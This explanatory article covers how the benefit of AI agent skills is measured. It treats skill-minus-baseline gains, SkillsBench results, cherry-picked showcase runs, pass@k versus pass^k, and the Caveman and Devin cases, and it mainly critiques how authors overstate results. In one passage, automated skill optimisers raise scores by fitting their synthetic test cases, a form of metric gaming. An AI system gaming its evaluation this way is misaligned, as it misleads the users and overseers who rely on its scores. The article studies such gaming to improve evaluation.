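# Selected showcases and metric gaming in evaluations of AI agent skills

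## What an agent skill is and how its success is measured

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads for a certain kind of task. An AI agent here is a language model that works in steps, reading files, running commands and checking the results until it finishes the job or stops without finishing. Skills exist because a capable model can still lack the know-how a job needs, such as the statistical method a government agency prescribes or the way one company lays out its contracts. Once someone writes the procedure down, any agent with the folder can follow it, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the folder helps.

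### The folder, and how an agent reads it

A skill needs only a text file named SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published definition of the format, requires a name field and a description field at the top of the file. The description explains what the skill does and when to use it, in at most 1,024 characters. The instructions follow these fields, in whatever form the author likes. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

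An agent reads a skill in stages. The harness is the program that runs the model, gives it tools and controls what text it sees. When a session starts, the harness shows the model only the name and description of each installed skill, which take up roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per skill. If the model judges that a description matches the task, it reads the body of SKILL.md. It opens scripts and reference files only when the task requires them.

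Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the format on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. Its worked example is a skill for PDF files. Claude could already understand a PDF but had trouble filling in a form, so Anthropic put the form-filling instructions in a separate file, which Claude opens only when there is a form to fill, and added a script that lists the form's fields. Reading in stages like this means that a large library of skills adds little to what the agent has to read. It also means that a skill can fail before the agent reads its instructions. If the description is too narrow, the agent never opens the folder, and if it is too broad, the agent opens it for the wrong jobs.

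Anthropic made the format an open standard on 18 December 2025. Within a day or so, the standard's homepage listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among its adopters (Willison, 2025), and OpenAI's coding agent Codex joined them on 20 December. By November 2026, every major harness shipped with skills, according to *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The number of public skills rose from about 37,000 in a January 2026 count to about two million in a count that spring, though the larger figure includes duplicates across sources. About 60% of the skills whose files were still available consist only of a SKILL.md file.

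### One evaluation from start to finish

SkillsBench, a public set of tasks for testing skills, includes a task called flood-risk-analysis. The agent receives river-flow records from the US Geological Survey and must identify the stations at risk of flooding, which involves estimating how often floods of a given size recur. The skill for this task specifies the Log-Pearson Type III, the probability distribution the Survey uses for these estimates, and gives the exact function calls.

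The task package contains a prompt, input data, instructions for building the computing environment, a reference solution and a verifier, the program that determines whether a run succeeded. A person wrote the prompt, which never mentions a skill. The reference solution has to pass the verifier before any agent attempts the task, because a failure would mean something is wrong with the task.

Each run then takes place in a fresh container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer, and the system deletes it afterwards. Otherwise, an agent might succeed because it found notes or half-finished files from an earlier attempt, and not because of the skill. Dong and colleagues therefore start each standard run with a new session, a new working folder and an empty memory. They also hide the reference solution and the verifier's code from the agent.

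Inside the container, the agent reads the prompt, may open the skill, writes code, fixes errors and saves an answer. The harness records these steps as the run's trajectory. The verifier checks only the final files, and in SkillsBench it gives a 1 if every check passes and a 0 otherwise. Only the trajectory can show whether the agent opened the skill, and so whether the skill could have contributed to a pass.

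Since the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, SkillsBench makes three runs of every task, averages them, and then averages across tasks. And then it does everything again without the skill: same model, same harness, same prompt, same verifier. On the flood task, 18 pairings of a model with a harness made 54 runs in each condition. Without the skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed, which is one run. With the skill 68.5% passed, or 37 runs. (It is one of the ten largest effects among the benchmark's 87 tasks, so it makes a clear example and a poor guide to the typical skill.)

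### The gain over no skill

The quantity of interest is a subtraction:

gain over no skill = success rate with the skill − success rate without it

where the agent and the tasks are the same on both sides, and the result is in percentage points. Some sources call it "skill lift".

Suppose an author reports that an agent with a certain skill succeeded in 18 runs out of 20, a rate of 90%. That sounds like a good skill. Now suppose that the same agent without the skill succeeds in 10 runs out of 20. The gain is 40 points, and the skill is very good indeed. If the agent alone succeeds in 18, the gain is zero and the folder is dead weight. If it succeeds in 19, the gain is −5 points and the skill may be doing harm. The reported 90% is the same in all three cases, so it cannot tell them apart. (Twenty runs a side isn't many, either. The standard error on that −5 is about 8 points, so the test could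 not separate slight harm from no effect.)

Real results show the same thing. In SkillsBench's latest aggregate, skills raise Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 45.7% to 54.1%, a gain of 8.4 points. In the same harness with the same skills, MiniMax M3's pass rate rises from 29.7% to 53.0%, a gain of 23.3 points. If only the pass rates with skills were reported, the skills would seem to help both models about equally.

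A high baseline also leaves less room for improvement, so researchers often report a normalised gain next to the plain one. The normalised gain is the plain gain divided by the distance from the baseline to 100%. For example, it is four fifths for a rise from 50% to 90%, but only one third for a rise from 85% to 90%.

OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* walks through a complete evaluation of a skill that sets up a small demonstration app, from the prompt and the recorded run to the checks and a score to compare over time. However, it never runs the task without the skill. The procedure is useful for catching a new version that is worse than the last one, but a skill that never helped could pass every time. The open standard's guide, Agent Skills' *evaluating skills*, tells skill authors to also run the same prompt without the skill, or with the previous version if they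 are improving an existing skill.

Even with a baseline, the score has to measure something an agent could in principle achieve without the skill. In August 2026, NVIDIA published with-and-without results for more than 300 skills that cover its own products. Average correctness rose from 46 to 87 out of 100. "Discoverability" rose almost as much, from 42 to 82, but that score depends partly on whether the agent found and loaded the right skill, which it cannot do when no skill is installed. The correctness figure is therefore better evidence, although NVIDIA tested its own skills and gave the agent only one attempt per task for most of them.

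### SkillsBench

The current release, BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, has 87 tasks and sets aside 14 more that need credentials or don't fit the test system. It tests agents under three conditions: with no skill, with a curated skill (one that people have selected and reviewed), and with a skill written by an agent. In the third condition, an agent writes a skill for the task without solving it, and a fresh session then attempts the task using that skill.

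The main comparison covers 18 pairings of model and harness and 9,396 runs. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points, with gains for individual pairings between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The survey *SoK* (2026) gives figures from the earlier version, which covered 7 pairings and 7,308 trajectories. There the pass rate rose from 24.3% to 40.6%, which the survey reports as 16.2 points. The average gain barely changed between the two versions, which is mildly reassuring because both the tasks and the models changed.

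The result for self-written skills did change. In its first version, *SkillsBench* reported that they offered no benefit. In the latest one they do damage, on all three pairings that the team tested:

| Harness and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

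Poor results with self-written skills don't necessarily mean that models write bad instructions. The team read a small sample of trajectories from Codex and Gemini CLI, and 10 of 12 showed no sign that the agent had opened the self-written skill. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill took up effort that should have gone into the task. Some agents did use what they had written and repeated a mistake that it stated confidently. The scores combine all these cases, so they measure the whole procedure of having one agent write a skill and relying on another to find it, not just the quality of the text.

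Vals AI, an outside evaluation company, ran the same tasks with newer models. Its *SkillsBench* (2026) found gains of 17.6 to 25.4 points for ten of its 36 entries, which supports the claim that the 16.6-point gain reflects a real effect on these tasks. The results are weak evidence about other tasks, and the original SkillsBench excluded tasks that agents could solve without guidance. Dong and colleagues point out that a curated skill spares the agent from having to recognise which of many installed skills applies, so they treat the curated gain as an upper bound on what a working agent would get. Their own benchmark will measure the difference, but its results are not yet available.

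### Failing skills that look successful

A failing skill is one with which an agent succeeds no more often than the same agent does without it, across the scenarios the skill is supposed to cover. A scenario is one kind of situation, with its own task, inputs and conditions for success. This definition refers to the underlying success rates, which any finite set of runs can only estimate.

A skill can fail even when the agent using it has an excellent success rate, because the agent may do just as well without it. A skill that once helped can also become a failing one without being changed. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, which describes a tool for writing and testing skills, notes that a skill is no longer necessary once a newer model passes the tests without it. The same post describes skills that encode a team's own way of working, for jobs the model can already do. Tests of these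 skills have to check whether the agent works the team's way, because a test of the outcome alone would show no gain even from a skill that does exactly what the team wants.

When skills lowered scores in SkillsBench, the trajectories usually showed agents following a sound but complex procedure where a simple one would have worked, or abandoning a good approach of their own to follow the skill's instructions.

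An author who knows that a skill doesn't help can make it look successful by publishing only the runs that passed. I suspect such deliberate misreporting is not the most common reason that failing skills look successful, and nothing below depends on it.

An author can end up overstating a skill's success rate without being dishonest. They might test the skill on the tasks they had in mind while writing it, blame a failed run on a bad connection and repeat it, and keep the best result for the demonstration. Each step is reasonable, but together they produce a higher success rate than users will get.

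*Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that rewrite skills automatically. One of them, Skills-Coach, produces several versions of a skill, runs them on synthetic cases and builds on the version with the highest score. Such a system can select a change that raises the score because it suits those particular cases over one that would help elsewhere. This is metric gaming, a rise in the score without a rise in what the score is meant to measure, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

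The published number can look the same in all these cases, but the remedies differ. The threat of penalties may deter a liar, but it does nothing about an honest author's habits. An optimiser will keep exploiting a weak test until somebody changes the test or checks the skill on tasks the optimiser can't access.

Comparing results with and without a skill does not settle whether the skill works, because people can distort a gain as easily as a success rate. Several choices come between the containerized runs and the claim that the skill works. People choose which scenarios to test, which requirements the verifier checks, and which runs to show. Whoever revises the skill, whether a person or a program, chooses which scores to base the revisions on. Someone then combines the results into one figure, and someone, quite possibly the person who wrote the skill, judges whether that figure is good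 enough.

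## How showing only the good runs hides a failing skill

An author can make a failing skill look good without writing anything false. They run an agent with the skill many times, and some of the runs succeed. They show a few of the successes in a video or on the project's front page without mentioning how many runs they made, so viewers see no failures. A showcase is a run picked out in this way as evidence that a skill works.

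### Three successes from thirty runs

It doesn't take many runs to get a showcase out of a poor skill. Suppose that each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly s successes in n runs:

P(s successes in n runs) = C(n, s) × pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose which s of the n runs succeed. Now take a skill that succeeds in 20% of runs, and an author who makes 30 runs and wants three successes to show. The author falls short only with zero, one or two successes:

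- none: 0.8³⁰ = 0.1%
- one: 30 × 0.2 × 0.8²⁹ = 0.9%
- two: 435 × 0.2² × 0.8²⁸ = 3.4%

Suppose an agent with a skill has a 20% chance of success on each run, and the skill's author runs it 30 times to get three successes for a video. The chance of getting fewer than three is 4.4%, so the author has about a 96% chance of getting enough. On average there will be six, which leaves some room to pick the tidiest. If the same agent succeeds in 30% of runs without the skill, the skill is failing because it lowers the success rate, but the video looks the same.

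One way to measure how much the three successes should count is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if one claim is true divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. Suppose the author announces three runs in advance and shows all three. A skill that works 80% of the time succeeds in all three with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and one that works 20% of the time does so with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The evidence favours the better skill by 64 to 1.

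If the author picked the three successful runs from 30, the viewer learns only that at least three runs succeeded. That is practically certain for a skill that succeeds 80% of the time and 96% likely for one that succeeds 20% of the time, a ratio of about 1.05 to 1. A viewer who began undecided between the two should end up only 51% confident in the better skill, compared with 98% if the three were the only runs. The ratio rises when fewer runs are hidden, to about 3 to 1 for three successes picked from ten runs and about 16 to 1 for three picked from five. But a viewer who doesn't know the number of runs can't tell which ratio applies.

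If the author had included the total number of runs and written "6 of 30 runs succeeded", the evidence would have favoured the 20% skill by 4¹⁸ to 1, or about 69 billion to 1.

A showcased success may also have nothing to do with the skill. *Agentic testing*, a comparison from September 2026, had agents write a program for the Zstd compression format and checked the results with hidden tests. It tested several popular software-testing skills, with 160 runs for each. One skill came from a collection with 250,000 stars (bookmarks from users) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Seven agents never opened that skill, and nine opened it late and barely used it. All 16 passed every hidden test, while agents that opened it early did worse. This is weak evidence that the skill did harm, because the groups are small and agents may skip a skill when the work is going well. But the skill's author could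 have made a demo video entirely from successful runs in which the agent barely used the skill or never opened it.

### Success at least once and success every time

The same selection can happen inside a metric. Evaluators who make several runs of each task often report one of two figures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task on which each run succeeds with probability p:

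pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

| Success rate per run | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |

A skill with a 50% success rate has a pass@3 of 87.5%, which is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. Someone who quotes that figure as the skill's reliability has, in effect, run every task three times and shown only the best run. A user who runs the skill once has a 50% chance of success, and a user who needs three successes in a row has a 12.5% chance.

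Nobody knows p, so evaluators estimate both figures from a finite number of runs. If c of m runs on a task succeeded, the standard estimates, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write them, are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

averaged over all tasks. The fractions count the possible groups of k runs: out of all the groups one could draw from the m runs, how many contain only failures, or only successes? With 5 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups, of which 10 contain only successes and 10 only failures. The estimates are 91.7% and 8.3%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) instead raises the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives 12.5% for pass^3. That shortcut comes out too high on average when there are few runs.

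Claims about the gap between pass@k and pass^k also need checking. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) calls pass@k "dangerously misleading" for agents meant for production, and cites "empirical testing" in which an agent scored 97% on pass@3 and about 34% on pass^3. The formulas give the same numbers for any agent with a 70% success rate, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* presents them as a worked example. The warning is sound, but these figures aren't evidence of how real agents perform.

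Better evidence comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 507 office tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with 20 runs of each task. A run passed only if the company's records ended up in the right state with no unwanted changes. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.93% all 20 times. Someone could use an agent that fails about half the time to film a successful run of nearly nine tasks in ten. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and solved 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times.

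These results also show that an average rate doesn't determine the other two figures. If Qwen had a 51.7% chance of solving each task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about two tasks in a million. It did so on 10.93% of tasks because it nearly always solves some tasks and rarely solves others.

Even with only three runs per task, agents score much higher when one success is enough than when all three runs must succeed. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores are two to three times as high. On 48 data-analysis tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash scored 54.2% when one success was enough and 31.2% when all three runs had to succeed.

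### Quieter ways to lose a failure

Several habits, all of them common among honest authors, have the same effect on a result without anyone picking runs to show.

Some runs fail because a server went down or a container ran out of memory, and it is reasonable not to blame the skill for these. But people look for such causes mainly when a run has failed. Suppose 10 of 20 runs succeed, and the author attributes four of the ten failures to infrastructure and excludes them. The success rate rises from 50% to 10 out of 16, or 62.5%, but nobody will have checked whether the same faults also occurred in the successful runs.

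Exclusions can affect a result even when the evaluator reports them. *Agentic testing* left out the runs in which one tool exceeded its 192 GiB of memory, and notes that this biases the tool's result in an unknown direction. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, citing an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, says that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified (a test in which agents fix real software bugs) when it evaluated two of its models. Readers can at least calculate how much the 23 missing problems could change a score. For example, a score of 70% on 477 problems would be between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500.

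Another habit is to rerun a failed task and keep the success. If the author allows two retries, the reported success rate is actually pass@3. When only the runs with the skill get retries, a skill that does nothing appears to gain 37.5 points over a 50% baseline.

Choosing when to stop can also make a useless skill look helpful. Suppose an author compares runs with and without a skill that makes no difference, and counts only the pairs in which one run passes and the other fails. Each such pair is as likely to favour the skill as the baseline. If the author always counts ten pairs, the skill will finish ahead 38% of the time. If the author checks after every pair and stops as soon as the skill is ahead, up to a limit of ten pairs, it will finish ahead 75% of the time.

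The last of these habits is to compare the skill's best result with an ordinary result without it. Bjarnason and colleagues put several coding agents through SWE-bench Verified ten times each, with nothing changed between rounds. The best and worst rounds of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 23.9% and reached 26.4% in its best round, so anyone who compared the two would have credited it with 2.5 points for nothing. The models they used are well behind today's best, but the variation has a statistical cause that better models don't remove, and a smaller benchmark makes it worse. If the noise scales in the usual way, the best of ten rounds on the 87 tasks of SkillsBench would beat the average by about 5 points. (SkillsBench itself reports averages, not best rounds.)

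An author who writes several versions of a skill and keeps the highest-scoring one is also selecting for luck, and skill optimisers do this on a large scale.

### The Caveman skill

Caveman is a skill that makes an agent talk in clipped, caveman-like English, which saves money because customers pay by the token. Its author, Julius Brussee, advertises 65% fewer output tokens. A copy of the project's front page, *caveman*, gives the saving as about 75% and shows an answer with and without the skill. The skill became very popular, and 404 Media's *Companies Are Making Claude and Codex Talk Like Cavemen* found firms using it to hold down their AI bills.

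pantheon-org's *juliusbrussee-caveman* (2026) looked at what lay behind the claim. The project contained a script that puts ten fixed developer questions to a model, three times with the skill and three times without, but the folder for its results was empty. A second test in the project used ten other questions, such as the difference between two network protocols, with one run of each. It included a useful control, a model told simply to "Answer concisely." By a rough count of characters, the typical Caveman answer was about half as long as the concise one. On one question it was 89% shorter and on another it was 2% longer, so the choice of question decides how good a before-and-after example looks.

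Two independent tests followed, both on agents doing real work. Cavaglione (2026), in *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 101 coding tasks with and without the Caveman instructions. He reported excluding nine tasks that he found to be defective. On the remaining 92, the instructions reduced output by 14% overall. But output rose on about a third of the tasks, and it doubled on one because the agent kept exploring the code after fixing the bug.

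Cavaglione explains that the saving was nowhere near 65% because agents write little prose. Without the skill, only 13.3% of the output was ordinary text, and the rest was code and commands, which Caveman leaves alone. But his figures suggest the shorter prose accounts for little more than a third of the 14% saving. The rest came from fewer or shorter commands and code, which may be a side effect of the skill or just luck.

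JetBrains' *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026) reports a later test on 86 of the SkillsBench tasks with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, forced the skill on in every run to measure the most it could save, and removed excluded tasks from both sides of the comparison. Over 82 pairs of runs, output fell by 8.5%. The skill had no detectable effect on the quality of the work. Scores were higher with it on 8 tasks, lower on 10 and the same on 64.

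JetBrains' first test ran each of ten tasks once and showed a saving of 29.5%. When JetBrains ran ten tasks three times each, the saving was 6.7%. A less careful team could have published the first figure and truthfully said it had tested the skill on real tasks. Single runs distorted the costs too. In the large test, the skill used fewer tokens but raised the total bill by 11.6%, because one run with it cost $8.29, against $0.33 for the same task without it. In an earlier test, the same task had produced an expensive run without the skill.

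Most of the gap between 65% and 8.5% arises because the first figure comes from chat questions and the second from agent work. The original claim may not have involved any hidden runs. Caveman didn't fail outright either, since it saved some tokens and was never advertised as improving the work. But a striking example and a small test spread widely before anyone published a larger test, and the larger test could easily have gone wrong in the same way.

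### Devin, an earlier case

The best-documented showcase in the strict sense, a filmed run followed by an independent trial, is older and concerns a whole agent. In March 2024, Cognition introduced Devin as an autonomous software engineer. One video appeared to show it completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the developer Carl Brown examined the video the following month and concluded that Devin hadn't done the advertised job, but had fixed errors in its own code.

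Answer.AI, a research lab, used Devin for a month and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin failed at 14 of 20 tasks, succeeded at 3, and had inconclusive results on the other 3. The team's first task, copying data from one program to another, went well, and so did another early one. If the team had stopped there, it would have reported a perfect record. It could also have made an impressive video from the three successes. Instead, it listed all 20 tasks in an appendix, with what it asked for and what went wrong.

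At the launch, Cognition also published Devin's success rate on a benchmark of real GitHub issues, which was 13.86%. That is close to Answer.AI's 3 in 20, but the tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence. Anyone who relied on the benchmark figure instead of the video would have expected Devin to fail most of the time.

None of this describes today's Devin. In *Testing Devin* (2024), one user reported a single full success in ten tasks. Four months later the same user was personally paying for Devin, and in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compared it to having several interns, but complained that it still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. Cognition has since claimed that use by large companies grew by 50% a month for six months, a figure that Amplifying (2026) repeats, but growth in use is not a success rate either.

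### What published evaluations disclose

A careful reader could correct for all this if authors described what they ran. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) checked for such descriptions in eight well-known papers that introduce agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and in four that introduce older tests without agents. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields: the exact version and portion of the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings (including the number of runs per task and how they were combined), the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The average was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the others.

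Cost was the worst field, with all eight agent papers scoring zero. Reported costs would reveal hidden selection. Without them, a reader can't tell a score based on one attempt per task from one based on the best of a thousand. The audit also describes "silent subsetting", in which authors test on part of a benchmark without saying so, usually to save money.

One auditor scored the papers in a single pass, using only the abstract and the project's web page for two of them. The corpus is small, and most of it dates from before agent skills existed. The explanation for the gap is also doubtful. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which applies only to agents, lowers the agent papers' scores, but these papers average 0.44 in that field, and their overall score would drop to about 0.36 without it. A low score doesn't mean that the experiment was bad. The audit found omissions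 but no false statements, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that a fully disclosed experiment can still be a poor one.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a larger audit, found similar results in 227 papers that use a language model as judge to compare AI systems. Where the question applied, about 20% of papers reported repeating their measurements and about 46% gave any measure of uncertainty. A language model read the papers, and manual spot checks agreed with it about 88% of the time.

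### Counting, planning and publishing

The simplest remedy is to report the number of runs and the number of successes. This exposes a showcase that leaves out failed runs, but the author still decides which runs count as the test. Suppose an author tries a skill that succeeds half the time in 20 batches of ten runs. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one batch will contain eight or more successes. The author can then truthfully report "eight out of ten" for that batch and treat the other 19 as practice.

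To rule this out, the author has to fix a plan in advance that specifies the tasks, the number of runs, what counts as an infrastructure error, when to stop, and which comparisons to make. The rules for errors and retries should be the same with and without the skill. *Agentic testing* partly did this by publishing guesses made before the test, including one, at 65% confidence, that the skill from the popular collection would not beat having no skill. A plan only binds the author if someone else can see when it was made, and even then the author may have tried several plans in private and registered the one that worked.

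Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the number of runs from the size of the effect to be detected. If a skill raises success from 50% to 70%, about 90 runs with the skill and 90 without it give an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. Having the same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 runs with the skill and 1,560 without it. JetBrains paid about $106 for 240 runs, and at that price the second test would cost roughly $1,400. A company can afford that, but it is a lot for someone who shares a skill for free, so small gains will often go unproven.

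Publishing every trajectory goes further, because outsiders can recount the results, look at the excluded runs and check whether the agent even opened the skill. Cavaglione published all his transcripts. By reading them, he found out why the skill had doubled the output on one task, which the averages could not explain. But a complete archive is long. The 60,000 trajectories that Bjarnason and colleagues collected average more than 400,000 tokens each, about the length of several novels. Transcripts can also contain confidential data, and publishing them puts task solutions online, where later models may learn them.

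A random sample is easier to read than all 30 runs and keeps most of their value. If three runs drawn at random from the 30 are all successes, they favour an 80% skill over a 20% skill by the original 64 to 1, because the author did not choose them. Somebody other than the author should draw the sample, or the author should fix the sampling method before the first run. The sample must also be large enough for its purpose. A sample of 20 runs has a 36% chance of missing a fault that spoils one run in twenty.

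With both forms of publication, an author can delete runs before anyone counts them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi want the harness to record every run automatically, with its settings, cost and type of failure. That would prevent accidental omissions, but it can't stop someone who owns the machine from deliberately deleting runs. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published score come with an audit trail, including scores on companies' private benchmarks. For now, only the companies that report those private scores can see the runs behind them.

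### What a showcase is good for

One genuine success is enough to prove that an agent can do a task, such as filling in a certain tax form. The trajectory also shows which steps the agent took and where it nearly went wrong, and a person writing or repairing a skill can learn more from that than from a percentage. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that the gap between an agent's success rate on one attempt and its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts (pass@k) reveals solutions that the agent can find but doesn't find consistently. Developers may be able to train the agent to find these more often, though the paper notes that pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well the agent will do after such training.

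A skill that succeeds only occasionally is also useful when failures do little harm and are easy to spot. If a program can check each answer reliably, a user can rerun a skill that succeeds 20% of the time until it works, which takes five attempts on average. Pass@k is then the right figure to report, along with the cost of the failed attempts.

A showcase proves that an agent can succeed with the skill installed, but the agent might have succeeded without it. Even on SkillsBench's flood-risk task, one run without the skill passed, and a video of that run would have looked just as convincing.

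## Testing a skill on scenarios that suit it

An author can count every run and publish every trajectory and still mislead readers if the test scenarios happen to suit the skill. Suppose a skill's description covers ten scenarios. The skill raises the agent's success rate by 40 percentage points in two of them and lowers it by 10 points in each of the other eight. If users meet all ten equally often, the average gain is (2 × 40 − 8 × 10) / 10 = 0, so the skill doesn't help overall. An author who tests only the two good scenarios will report a gain of 40 points. More runs of those two scenarios will make that figure more precise but won't reveal the losses in the other eight.

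People write a skill with certain jobs in mind and think of the same jobs when they write the tests, so they can end up with easy cases without looking for them.

### One author for the task and the skill

SkillsBench asks contributors to submit a folder of skills with each task. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of an earlier release with 84 tasks, found that the task's author had uploaded the skill in every case it examined in the public repository.

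The main example is a task about how hedge funds' holdings changed between the second and third quarters of 2025, based on Form 13F, the quarterly report that large US investment managers file on their holdings. The skill for it, 13f-analyzer, includes a Python script for comparing holdings "from 2025-q2 to 2025-q3". Someone clearly prepared the skill for this question, though its folder doesn't contain the answer. In the current release, the pass rate on the task rises from 0% without the skill to 68.5% with it, the third-largest effect among the 87 tasks. Nobody has measured how much of the increase comes from the matching dates. It may be only a little, since an agent could probably change two dates in a working script.

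Other skills fit their tasks closely without repeating any of the details. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where the agent must find the days when rivers flooded at US Geological Survey stations. One of the task's three skills explains how to download the water levels, another contains the web address of the official flood thresholds, and the third has code for counting the days. An agent that reads all three has most of the solution.

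According to the SkillsBench paper, however, contributors take skills from public repositories or their own earlier work, independently of the benchmark. An automated check then rejects skills that contain a task's filenames, constants or expected outputs, and a maintainer reviews the rest. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) likewise describes the skills as high-quality public ones, not notes for particular tasks.

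These accounts are hard to reconcile with the critique. An upload record shows who added a file, not who wrote it or when, so some contributors may have uploaded skills they already had. But that doesn't explain the two quarters. The benchmark's rules forbid including values from a task's specification, so either the check missed this script or someone uploaded it before the rule applied. The script may also have changed since the critique appeared.

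There is a good case for having one person write both, and *SkillsBench Review* concedes it. The arrangement guarantees that the skill is relevant. If an agent gains nothing from a skill that somebody picked at random, the skill may be bad or it may simply be about something else. If it gains nothing from a skill made for the task, irrelevance is no longer an excuse. The test therefore measures what a well-matched skill can do, which is just what a company wants to know before it writes a skill for a report that it files every quarter. The result becomes misleading when people quote it for skills in general, or for jobs the author never tried. (The critique proposes that different people write the task and the skill.)

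### Which tasks get into the benchmark

The choice of tasks can make skills look better across a whole benchmark in the same way. SkillsBench's reviewers run each candidate task with and without its skills, and they reject tasks where the skills make no measurable difference. This makes sense for comparing how well agents use skills, because a task on which skills change nothing can't separate the agents. But it also raises the average gain by leaving out skills that do nothing. If skills added 30 points on half of the candidate tasks and nothing on the other half, the average gain would be 15 points before the rejections and 30 after them. Some failures remain after the filter, with skills lowering scores on 13 of the 87 remaining tasks, by as much as 7.4 points.

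Contributors are also an unusual group. Anyone who got a task accepted became a co-author of the SkillsBench paper, and *SkillsBench Review* argues that this appeals more to graduate students than to nurses or lawyers. The release it examined had 17 tasks in software engineering, two in healthcare and none in law. The largest reported gains were 51.9 points in healthcare and 41.9 points in manufacturing, which had three tasks. Two tasks are too few to support a claim about healthcare, however many times each is run. The current release covers eight fields with at least five tasks each, and the SkillsBench paper warns readers not to generalise from the two smallest.

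The benchmark also requires that a program can check each answer. Judging whether a non-compete clause is enforceable wouldn't qualify, though a skill might help a lawyer a great deal with it. Contributors didn't have to estimate how often a task comes up at work. People mostly write skills for jobs that recur, so a gain on a rare task is worth less to them than the same gain on a daily one.

### From hand-picked skills to 34,000

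Liu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from curated skills remains under less favourable conditions. They collected 34,198 skills from two public directories, keeping only those with permissive licences and removing duplicates and malformed files. They then ran each of 84 SkillsBench tasks three times under each of six conditions.

In the most favourable condition, the agent receives the curated skills and an instruction to load all of them. The usual SkillsBench condition provides the same skills but lets the agent decide whether to open them. The third condition makes the choice harder by adding distractors, which are other skills found by searching the collection, so that the agent has five to choose from. In the fourth, the agent receives no skills directly and must pick five by searching the whole collection, which includes the curated skills. In the fifth and hardest condition,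 the team removes the curated skills, leaving only skills that other people wrote for other purposes. The sixth condition is the baseline with no skills.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, agent told to load them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills among distractors | 43.5% | (chart only) | 33.7% |
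| Agent searches, curated skills in the collection | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches, curated skills removed | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain over its no-skill baseline shrinks at every step, from 20.0 points to 15.8, 8.1, 4.7 and 3.0. Kimi and Qwen end below their baselines, by 2.0 and 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues describe the decline as consistent, which is true overall but not at every step. Qwen did slightly better with distractors than without, and Kimi did no better when told to load its skills than when left to choose.

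The models also lose their gains under different conditions. Claude's largest single loss, 7.7 points, comes from the distractors. Kimi still gains 11.7 points when it has to search for the skills, but loses all of that gain when the curated skills are no longer available.

Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant skills mislead the weaker models, which waste effort on instructions they should have ignored. This is plausible, but the study is too small to show it. Each rate comes from 252 runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error on the difference between two rates near 20% is about 3.6 points, so Kimi's loss, Qwen's loss and Claude's remaining gain of 3.0 points are all indistinguishable from zero. The data do show that gains of 11 to 17 points with curated skills fell to roughly zero without them.

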